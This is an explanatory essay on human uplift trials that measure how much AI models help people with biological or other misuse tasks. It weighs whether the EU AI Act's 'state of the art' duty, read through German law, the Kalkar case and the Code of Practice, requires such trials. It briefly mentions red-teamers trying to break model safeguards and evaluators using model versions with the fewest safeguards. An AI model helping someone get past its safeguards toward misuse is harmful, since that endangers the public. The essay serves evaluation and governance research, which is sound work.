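# Human uplift trials for AI misuse risk: state of the art or state of science?

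## What is a human uplift trial?

A human uplift trial is a controlled study of how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers give the model to one group of participants, leave a comparison group with ordinary tools such as internet search, set both groups the same task and compare their results. The uplift is the difference that access to the model causes. Economists and software engineers use the same design to study productivity. AI safety researchers use it to study misuse, testing whether a model would let someone carry out part of a biological, chemical or cyber attack that they could not have managed with a search engine. AI developers, the research organisation RAND, government institutes and non-profit laboratories have run a small number of these trials since 2024, most of them in biology.

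Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This raises the question of whether a company that is about to release such a model, and has already run every automated biology test it could find, must also recruit a few hundred people and observe what they can do with it. Technology law ranks methods by maturity, from those that most practitioners have long used to those that exist only at the edge of research. Where uplift trials fall in that ranking determines whether the duty to use the state of the art covers them.

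Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer, because access to a model does not always improve performance. For their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Organisations also use the word in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for the field, RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute thinks of bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another. A developer could therefore report "uplift" in OpenAI's sense without testing any human participants.

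### From a threat to a score

A trial begins with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and at which steps a model might help. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among the chemical and biological risks. Assessing that risk means comparing how people do with a model and without it, so a trial on people seems the natural test. But any one trial covers only a small part of the threat. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

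Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safe stand-in called a proxy task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, collects advice on designing these tasks from people with first-hand experience of uplift studies. A common solution is to have participants work with a harmless agent that resembles the dangerous one. The match is never perfect, and it is hard to tell how close it is. Several of the experts recommended trying the task on a few people before scaling up, and consulting specialists in the field throughout. The difficulty also needs tuning, because the trial can't show much difference if nearly everyone succeeds with a search engine alone or nearly everyone fails even with the model.

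Recruitment raises a similar problem. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they must decide which of an attacker's traits matter (education, laboratory background, familiarity with AI) and find people who share them. Convenient groups can give misleading results, because a developer's own employees are likely to be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with a security clearance may know too much about the subject. Bored participants are also less persistent than real attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying a decent hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones.

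The researchers then assign participants to the two groups, or arms, at random. If people could choose, those who were confident and technically minded might be more likely to pick the AI model, and their better results would partly reflect those traits. Random assignment balances such traits on average, including ones nobody thought to measure, so the model and luck are the only remaining explanations for a difference in results. A study that does this is called a randomised controlled trial, or RCT. Not every uplift study is fully randomised. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used two designs. Ten participants from outside the sciences alternated between working with and without AI models in a fixed rotation, so each person served as their own comparison. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had scientific or technical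 backgrounds, to a single condition.

What the treatment arm receives depends on the question. To learn what a model could contribute at its most dangerous, researchers may supply a version without safeguards and teach participants how to use it well. Both steps are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. But a lesson on using AI for the task can also teach some of the biology, and so inflate the measured uplift. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both arms the same lesson.

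The control arm usually has only the internet. This used to be simple to arrange, but search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through a tab that omits the summaries, and they logged every use of the AI models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that someone opened a chatbot elsewhere. Keeping the control arm away from the treatment is harder than in a drug trial, because participants can open a chatbot on their phones, while patients can rarely buy an experimental drug.

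Finally, assessors score the work. Medical researchers prefer that neither patients nor assessors know who received the drug. In an uplift trial, participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and no placebo for a chatbot exists. Their expectations can therefore affect the result. Participants who believe that AI will help them succeed may try harder, or stop checking. A careful trial still has assessors grade each answer or sample without knowing which arm it came from.

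### An invented trial

Suppose 200 people without biology training take part, 100 with the model and 100 with only the internet. They all attempt the same harmless procedure, and an assessor marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In the group with the model, 20 people succeed, compared with 10 in the group with only the internet.

Uplift can be stated as a difference (20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points) or as a ratio (20% divided by 10%, or 2). Both are correct, but they leave different impressions. If the success rates were 2% and 1%, the ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be only 1 percentage point. Anyone worried about how many more people could succeed needs the difference and the success rate without the model, not just the ratio.

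Neither figure is exact, because another draw of 200 people would have produced somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For the ratio it runs from about 0.99 to 4.05, where 1 would mean that the model made no difference. In plain words, these results fit a model that does nothing for its users, and they also fit a model that quadruples the number who succeed. Values near 2 fit better than values at either end. (The 95% describes the recipe: if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true ratio.)

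The interval for the difference, by the usual approximation, runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 points. It just excludes zero, while the interval for the ratio just includes 1. The same 30 successes therefore give a "statistically significant" result if the researchers report the difference but not if they report the ratio, and a regulator who read only whether the result was significant would learn very little. The interval for the ratio is also not evidence that the model is harmless, because it reaches 4.

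More participants would narrow the interval. With 400 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.85, which would largely settle whether there was any uplift. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates were 20% and 10%, a trial with 100 people per arm would have roughly an even chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 per arm. For comparison, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees, on subjects from biology to software engineering, and the median study had 110 participants in total.

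### Why not just test the model?

Most evaluations of AI models are easier to run than a human uplift trial. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model answers alone, and software or a grader marks the answers. Developers can rerun it on every new model. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time probing a model's knowledge and trying to break its safeguards. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes both methods alongside human uplift evaluations, but it includes a comparison with existing tools, such as internet search, only for the uplift evaluations.

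Red-teaming lacks that comparison because every red-teamer has the model. If a virologist gets a worrying answer from it, that is worth knowing, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the same virologist would have found it in a library that afternoon. Paskov and colleagues write that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

Benchmarks leave a different gap, but for some years it hardly mattered. If a model answered biology questions worse than biologists did, a developer could argue that it was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. A post on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains why that argument no longer works. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The UK government's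 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes AI systems outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

A high benchmark score cannot rule the risk out, but it does not establish it either, because a beginner has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and do any work that happens away from the screen. METR's post describes an uplift trial as measuring the model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. Zhang and colleagues note that a test with one question and one answer may understate what people achieve when they talk to several models for hours and check one against another. Such a test may also overstate what people achieve. In their own trial, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

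This is a good reason to run trials, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A trial that finds little uplift may mean that the model offers little help, or that the participants had not yet learned to use it. The difference matters a great deal for a model that will stay on the market for a year. Trials are also hard to repeat, because researchers must find a new group of people to test a newer model.

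### Novices, experts and the laboratory

Uplift depends on who receives the help, so researchers measure novice uplift in people without training in the field and expert uplift in people with it. Novice trials help show how many people could attempt an attack at all, and expert trials help show whether people who already have the skills could do something worse or do it sooner. A result for one group is weak evidence about the other. An explanation of the basics might greatly improve a beginner's chances but be useless to a virologist, while a subtle suggestion might help only someone who can recognize that it is good.

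Most of the effort so far has gone into testing novices, who are easier to recruit than experts. METR adds in its post that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that dual-use work by experts needs closer oversight. "Novice" is also a broad term. Zhang and colleagues used it for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, a group that included philosophy and English graduates but also programmers and professional AI model testers.

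The kind of task matters just as much. In many trials, participants work on paper or on a computer, answering questions, writing a plan or analysing data. In a wet-lab trial, they do physical work at a laboratory bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, calls the effect on such work "real uplift", to distinguish it from uplift in knowledge. Written tasks are easier to organise and let participants choose their own route to a solution, whereas a laboratory may have equipment for only one technique, and one participant can contaminate shared equipment and spoil the next person's samples. But a good written plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out, and a written task can miss help that matters only in the laboratory, such as advice on a photograph of an experiment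 that has gone wrong. Many of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted considered written tasks a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat.

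## How does technology law rank a method's maturity?

Experts often disagree about a young method, as they do about written tasks. A law that requires companies to use good methods therefore needs a way to decide when a new one is good enough. Because a list of methods in the statute would soon be out of date, lawmakers usually refer to a level of technical development and leave agencies and courts to decide which methods have reached it. German law has three such levels, from lowest to highest: the generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology (state of science for short).

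In German law, "state of the art" means advanced methods that demonstrably work, while the newest knowledge belongs to the "state of science". This order may surprise English speakers, for whom "state of the art" usually suggests the newest thing.

The German text of Article 55 of the AI Act uses "Stand der Technik", the German legal term for state of the art. This does not settle what the Act means, because the EU's Court of Justice gives terms in EU law a meaning independent of national law and compares all the language versions, and the Code of Practice has a separate definition. But German law directly addresses how much proof a method needs before a company has to use it, which Article 55 leaves open.

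### The reactor at Kalkar

The ranking goes back to a case about a nuclear reactor. On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A fast breeder is a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The local administrative court dismissed the claim, but the state's higher administrative court was worried about the dangers of producing and recycling plutonium, and thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors. It referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

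Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to grant a licence only if the applicant had taken every precaution necessary in the light of the state of science and technology. One objection was that operators could not tell from this wording what they had to do. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (8 August 1978, BVerfGE 49, 89) upheld the provision anyway. The judges thought rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety, so they accepted some legal uncertainty. As a result, agencies, and courts if someone sues, have to fill in what parliament left open.

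To explain how much work this involves, the judges compared three formulas that a legislature can choose from. The comparison takes up only a few paragraphs, and the case depended on only one of the formulas, the state of science, but lawyers and engineers have built a "three-step theory" on this comparison. In a guideline on the state of the art in IT security, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) credit the decision with introducing the three terms, although the Atomic Energy Act already contained one of them when the case began.

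### What each level requires

Suppose a chemical plant has to clean the air leaving its chimney. Most plants have used the same type of filter for twenty years. Two plants have installed a newer filter that catches far more dust, and a year of measurements confirms that it works. A research group has published evidence that even finer particles damage lungs. The group has a laboratory membrane that might catch them, but nobody has built one large enough for a chimney.

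If the statute refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, the plant needs only the old filter. A method meets this standard if practitioners recognise it and it has held up in use. This level is the easiest to apply because agencies and courts need only find out what most practitioners think. For example, Section 49 of Germany's Energy Industry Act requires operators of energy installations to observe the generally accepted rules, and presumes they have done so if they follow the technical rules of the electrical and gas industry associations. The drawback, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted, is that such a standard lags behind technical development.

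Section 3(6) of Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, which covers industrial pollution, defines the state of the art as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which a measure's practical suitability appears assured. If a statute refers to the state of the art, a plant has to install a newer filter that meets this definition, even if most of its competitors have not. An agency can't determine whether the filter meets it just by surveying the industry. According to the Kalkar decision, agencies and courts must enter into the dispute among engineers and determine what is technically necessary, suitable, appropriate and avoidable.

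The state of the art most plausibly requires evidence that a method works under real conditions, but not a long record across the whole industry. The German original of the decision says that general recognition and proof in practice *alone* are not decisive. The English translation says that the state of the art "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation", which, read literally, could cover a method nobody has tried. Section 3(6) supports the narrower German wording, since it is hard to call a measure's practical suitability assured if nobody has used it. An annex to the Act also lists comparable methods that operators have tried successfully among the factors to consider. The filter at two plants could meet this test, but the membrane could not, so the plant would not have to use it.

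The state of science standard instead requires whatever precautions are necessary according to the newest scientific knowledge. Under the Kalkar decision, the authorities must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically achievable, because what is feasible today does not limit what is necessary (the widely used English extract omits this passage). If this rule applied to the chemical plant, and scientists judged it necessary to catch the finer particles, the plant could not open until someone had built a full-size membrane.

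A state-of-the-art duty doesn't require an operator to use a method that nobody has shown to work, but under a state-of-science duty the lack of a mature method can stop the project. For AI, this difference could decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose scientists agreed that only a human uplift trial could show whether a model was safe to release, but nobody could yet run a reliable one. The company could still release the model under a state-of-the-art duty after using the best proven tests, but a state-of-science duty would keep it off the market.

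Even the state of science standard doesn't require absolute safety. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the authorities could license a reactor without ruling out future damage completely, but the graver the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be. Marburger (1981) describes the same relationship in technical safety law generally, where a lower probability is enough for the law to treat greater potential damage as a danger. The executive decides which remaining risks are acceptable, and courts have limited room to disagree. According to a legal pleading published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW, the Federal Administrative Court held in its 1985 judgment on the Wyhl nuclear plant that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own.

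Article 55 refers to the state of the art, and a court starts from the level that lawmakers chose. One could argue that advanced AI models should be held to the nuclear standard instead, because a biological attack might kill as many people as a reactor accident, and precautions against comparable harm shouldn't depend on what the industry can do. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but a weaker one about what the law already requires. The gravity of the harm can still affect how much effort a company must put into state-of-the-art methods.

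### How IT security experts score maturity

An engineer can't tell from a legal definition alone whether a particular method is state of the art. German IT security specialists ran into this problem in 2015, when a new IT Security Act required operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and energy suppliers, to keep their protection at the state of the art. *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that neither the national laws in this field nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explains the phrase in detail. The German IT security association TeleTrusT set up a task force to work out what it means, and publishes the resulting guideline in English with ENISA.

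The guideline has no legal force. It still has some practical weight because auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co.

Bartels and colleagues define the state of the art as the best-performing security measure available on the market for achieving the law's aim. On their account, a measure begins at the state of science and moves to the state of the art when it enters the market. As more companies adopt it and standards bodies write it down, it gradually becomes a generally accepted rule. It can also drop out of the ranking, for example when attackers learn to defeat it or the manufacturer stops supporting it. Companies therefore have to keep comparing their measures with the alternatives on the market.

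To place a measure, the task force scores it on two dimensions, which TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition, calls the degree of recognition and the degree of proof in practice. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Someone submits a description of the measure on a standard template, which contains a set of simple questions for each dimension.
2. Each question has three possible answers, corresponding to the three levels, and whoever answers must give reasons.
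3. The answers earn points, and the average for each dimension gives the measure a position on a chart, with proof in practice on the horizontal axis and recognition on the vertical axis.
4. IT security experts assess the submission anonymously on an online platform.
5. A panel discusses the results and accepts or rejects the submission. If it rejects one, it tells the author why, and the author can revise it and try again.

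Suppose the three answers are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, with 3 for the most established. A new measure gets 3, 3 and 2 for recognition, and 1, 1 and 2 for proof in practice. The averages are about 2.7 and 1.3, so experts think highly of it but hardly anyone has used it. The high score doesn't compensate for the low one, at least in the 2023 edition, where a measure that has not entered the market stays at the state of science however strongly experts support it.

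The slides *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), by UNINET, a consultancy that contributed to the guideline, give examples. They place multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, at the state of the art. They use post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, as a constructed example of a method that has not yet reached the state of the art.

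I would not treat such a score as a measurement, and the guideline itself presents it as a starting point that cannot replace a legal assessment of the individual case.

The task force also assumes that each measure suits its purpose, without checking each case. That may do little harm with disk encryption, but the main dispute about a method of measurement is often whether it measures the right thing. A high score would show that people use and respect the method, not that its results are valid. Many of the guideline's contributors also work for companies that sell IT security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in which measures count.

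The guideline is also ambiguous about whether a measure must be proven to work. Under its definition, a measure reaches the state of the art when it enters the market, but its general criteria require that a product "must have been tested successfully in practice". A product on its first day of sale could therefore meet the definition but fail the criteria. The testing requirement fits section 3(6) better, because being on sale is poor evidence that something works.

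*SMART* (2022) proposes a standardised assessment of software's market readiness and quality. It aims to fill gaps in existing assessments of technological readiness and to help companies meet state-of-the-art duties under the EU's network security rules. TeleTrusT has continued to revise its guideline, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports a completely revised edition.

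### Product liability and the newest knowledge

EU product liability law comes closer to the state of science. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, unless it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This is the development-risk defence, which some lawyers confusingly call the "state of the art defence", although common industry practice is not enough to establish it.

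The leading case is C-300/95, *Commission v United Kingdom*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1997. The UK's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission objected that this would let a manufacturer rely on what its competitors normally did. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the wording in a way that conflicted with EU law. But it also explained that the test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including the most advanced level, rather than the industry's practices and safety standards. That knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

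The standard counts only accessible knowledge, which keeps it from becoming absurd. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer could hardly have known of that work. But it could be expected to know of a single paper in a widely read international journal, even if most experts disagree with it.

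Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence, and the recitals again refer to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what the particular company knew.

The defence concerns what a manufacturer could have discovered about its product, and does not oblige anyone to run a particular test. But an uplift trial could still matter in a claim for damages, even if the method is too immature for a state-of-the-art duty to require it. If a published method would have revealed a defect, the developer could not defend itself simply by showing that nobody else in the industry used that method. The claimant would first have to establish that a model's usefulness to an attacker makes it defective, which is far from obvious.

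### Five criteria for an evaluation method

These rules were developed for reactors, chimneys and computer networks, so they need some adaptation before they fit a method of evaluating AI. The following five criteria are a synthesis of German legislation, the Kalkar decision, the TeleTrusT guideline and the wording of the AI Act. No statute, court or guideline lists all five together.

1. The method is available to those bound by the duty. Bartels and colleagues limit the state of the art to what companies can obtain in the trade in goods and services. For an evaluation, this means that a developer can run it or pay someone else to do so.
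2. The method has proved itself in practice. This follows from the "practical suitability" in section 3(6), and from the guideline's placing of measures with untested effects at the state of science. The Kalkar decision limits the criterion, because a method doesn't need a record of general use.
3. Leading experts recognise the method. UNINET labels one axis of its diagram in these terms. A majority of practitioners is unnecessary, since in the Kalkar decision majority opinion belongs to the generally accepted rules.
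4. Another team could repeat the method from a written protocol. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "standardised protocols", and the guideline calls for documentation that independent third parties can evaluate.
5. The method is economically feasible. The annex to the Federal Immission Control Act includes the relation between cost and benefit when authorities determine the state of the art.

The requirement for a written protocol has the weakest basis in general technology law. Bartels and colleagues associate written standards mainly with the generally accepted rules, so a method could reach the state of the art before anyone has standardised it. For AI evaluations, the requirement is based mostly on the word "standardised" in Article 55.

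Whether economic feasibility belongs in the definition is also disputed. Bartels and colleagues leave cost out because what is economical depends on the individual company and its need for protection. On their approach, an expensive method can be state of the art, and a company has to argue separately that using it would be disproportionate in its own case. German pollution law instead considers cost when deciding what the state of the art is for a given type of installation. Under that kind of definition, a developer could argue that an expensive trial was never state of the art for anyone.

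## What do AI laws require, and do they name uplift trials?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York mention human uplift trials. The EU's Code of Practice mentions them only in a list of examples. Whether a developer must run a trial therefore depends on how regulators and courts interpret a few general terms, above all "standardised", "state of the art" and "appropriate".

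### Article 55, phrase by phrase

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out "model evaluation" using "standardised" protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. This duty applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter said in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed the chapter would concern about 5 to 15 providers.

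The EU AI Act does not define "model evaluation", but I think an uplift trial would probably count as one. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a model's negative effects on public health and safety, and misuse harms anyone only if a person uses the model. A company could argue that a trial evaluates people, since half the participants never use the model, but those participants are the control group needed to isolate the model's effect.

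Article 55 names only one kind of evaluation, "adversarial testing", which usually means red-teaming. Participants in an uplift trial do something similar when they use a model for a task that resembles part of an attack, but the Code lists uplift studies separately from "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing". A developer can therefore meet this part of Article 55 without an uplift trial, and an uplift trial alone probably would not be enough.

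In Article 55, the phrase "reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools. Article 25(4), on contracts between suppliers and providers of high-risk AI systems, instead refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) keeps that wording. Article 55 lacks the words "generally acknowledged", so an evaluation method may need less recognition there. I would not rely much on this inference, because long statutes rarely use such phrases with perfect consistency, but it fits the German rule that a method can be state of the art before most practitioners accept it.

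Even if uplift trials are state of the art, Article 55(1)(a) does not require every developer to run one, because it does not require companies to use every state-of-the-art method. To argue that a developer must run one, the Commission would have to show that the developer's other tests left an important risk unmeasured. It could also use Article 55(1)(b) for that argument, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and does not contain the word "standardised".

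### Can a method qualify without a standard protocol?

On a strict reading, a company can evaluate a model "in accordance with" a standardised protocol only if an accepted protocol already exists. Researchers have proposed guidelines for running uplift trials and standards for reporting them, but these are still only proposals. On this reading, Article 55(1)(a) could not require a trial until a recognised body had adopted a protocol. This reading has some appeal because a company that faces a large fine should be able to find out beforehand what it has to do, and regulators can compare two models more easily if both developers followed the same procedure.

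On a looser reading, "standardised" describes how the evaluators work. They write the procedure down in advance, apply it the same way to every participant, and record enough for another team to repeat it. An uplift trial could qualify if its protocol fixed the task, recruitment criteria, scoring and statistical analysis before the first participant arrived.

The looser reading fits the rest of the Act better. The Act uses the term "harmonised standards" for formal standards from the European standards organisations, and Article 55(2) treats these as something that may come later. If paragraph 1 covered only methods with a formal standard, it would have required very little when it began to apply in August 2025. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, also allows them to describe results from "other evaluation methodologies" besides publicly available protocols.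 Under the strict reading, developers would also benefit from never agreeing on a protocol.

A company could write down a poor procedure and call it standardised, so the requirement that protocols reflect the state of the art has to exclude such procedures.

### The list in Measure 3.2

The Code is more specific. Measure 3.2, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) or effects. It then gives examples of methods:

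- question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and benchmarks
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a harmful trait
- simulations, and proxy evaluations that stand in for classified material

An uplift trial therefore counts as a model evaluation under the Code, but the list does not make one compulsory. The word "examples" introduces the list, and "and/or" joins its last items. A mandatory list could have used "including", which the Glossary defines as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Measure 3.2 does say that evaluations will "include open-ended testing", so signatories must do that testing.

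Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, gives its examples some force by requiring signatories to "take into account the exemplary methods listed below". Measure 3.2 has no such instruction.

But signatories cannot choose freely from the list either. Their methods must be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", which the Glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating that risk. If a new model does worse than older public models on every biology test, its developer has a good case for stopping at benchmarks. But if the model beats specialists on every test, the scores no longer help much with the question of what a beginner could do with it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could then reasonably ask how the developer answered that question. An uplift study is the method on the list designed to answer it.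 The developer might have another answer, such as safeguards that keep beginners from getting any dangerous help, but it would need evidence that they work.

Before release, a signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report with its evaluation results, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep its justification for relying on a particular state-of-the-art or more innovative method. The AI Office can therefore see whether a developer skipped uplift trials, even though the Code does not require a separate explanation for each example on the list.

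### When the strict rules apply

Measure 1.2 sets out two kinds of evaluation. Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. These can be automated and need not meet Appendix 3, which contains the Code's strict rules on quality. If the results are worrying, the signatory broadens its assessment or starts a full one. A full assessment is also mandatory before the model goes on the market, and its evaluations must meet Appendix 3.

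So developers have no reason under the Code to recruit new volunteers at every training checkpoint. A developer that runs an uplift trial would most naturally do so as part of the full assessment. It may also reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. These could include a trial on a previous model, but the old result would be a poor guide if the new model were much more capable.

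Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Much of the Glossary's description of internal validity is standard for randomised trials, including adequate sample sizes, statistical power, control of confounding variables and blinding. A small study would struggle to meet these criteria. The invented trial with 100 people per arm had only about an even chance of detecting a doubled success rate. If such a trial found no significant uplift, the developer could hardly present that result alone as rigorous evidence that the model was safe.

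External validity means that the results are a fair guide to what would happen outside the test. Harmless proxy tasks and paid volunteers make external validity harder to achieve in an uplift trial. The Glossary does not require a perfect match, and it lists documenting how the test environment differs from the real world as one way to show external validity.

Uplift trials fit the reproducibility criterion less well. The Glossary describes reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and evaluation conditions, which suits software. A research team can't repeat a trial with the same people, because they have already learned the task. But it can share its protocol, materials and anonymised data so that another team can repeat the trial with new participants, and the Glossary accepts peer review and independent reproduction as evidence.

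Appendix 3 also sets rules for elicitation. Signatories must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and evaluation teams need adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This supports giving such a version to the treatment arm. However, the Glossary defines elicitation as technical work on the model. That definition doesn't clearly cover teaching participants to ask better questions, which may matter just as much in a trial on novices.

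The drafters seem to have had mainly computer-based tests in mind, because they give at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate timing for most risks and methods. That is not long to recruit a few hundred people, train them, let them work and grade the results. But the rule itself is that teams get enough time for the method and its novelty, so a developer could not cite the 20 days as a reason to rush a trial.

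Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. External evaluators do not have to run an uplift trial either, because the same general rules apply to them under Appendix 3.5.

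### The Code's own "state of the art"

The Glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Its definition of "appropriate" also mentions more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. The Code thus has three levels, with the state of the art in the middle, as in German law.

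The wording is closer to the German state of science, though, because it does not mention proof in practice. If a laboratory published a new way of running uplift trials, the method might be at the forefront of research before anyone else had tried it.

Two other parts of the Code soften this. A method that gives unreliable results would fail Appendix 3, however new it is. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that cannot measure a risk well has to allow for the uncertainty with a safety margin, and has to stop the release only if the risk, with that margin, is no longer acceptable. The Kalkar decision was stricter, because authorities had to refuse the licence if a precaution was missing.

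The words "beyond best practice" matter in such a small industry because, if the Code required only what the providers themselves accepted, a dozen companies could keep uplift trials out of the requirements by not adopting them. But if all the companies came to accept uplift trials as the best available method, the trials would become best practice, and the state of the art, taken literally, would have to be something more advanced. The wording is clumsy, though a sensible regulator would not penalise a company for using the best method known.

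The Glossary's definitions apply only to the Code. The Court of Justice would interpret "state of the art" in Article 55 independently, and could decide that the phrase requires more practical proof than the Glossary does.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The Code is voluntary. On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that follow the Code can rely on it to show compliance, but its text says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

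By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to uplift trials. Meta was not on the list.

Companies that don't sign the Code are still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance through "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that they compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. Not running an uplift trial wouldn't automatically count as a gap, since signatories don't have to run one either. But a company that used only multiple-choice tests on a model with expert-level biology knowledge would have large gaps to explain.

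Until this summer, the Commission could have tried to extend the Code to everyone, because the original Article 56(6) allowed it to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, replaced that paragraph. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment, but can no longer give the code general validity. The Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged. Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to adopt common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, so binding rules on method remain possible.

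### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers choose their own methods. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. It must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a standard that resembles the generally accepted rules of technology more than the state of the art. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Because the framework only has to describe what a developer does, a company could meet that requirement without running any uplift trial.

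The law does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises an uplift trial before each major release and then skips one, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The threat of a penalty makes the promise more credible, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also contains a comparison much like the one in an uplift trial. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model provides if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer who wants to rely on this exclusion has to compare the model with what people can already find, as a trial does by including a control arm with internet access. However, the statute compares information rather than people's results, so a model that only organises public information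 for a beginner might fall within the exclusion and still produce considerable uplift.

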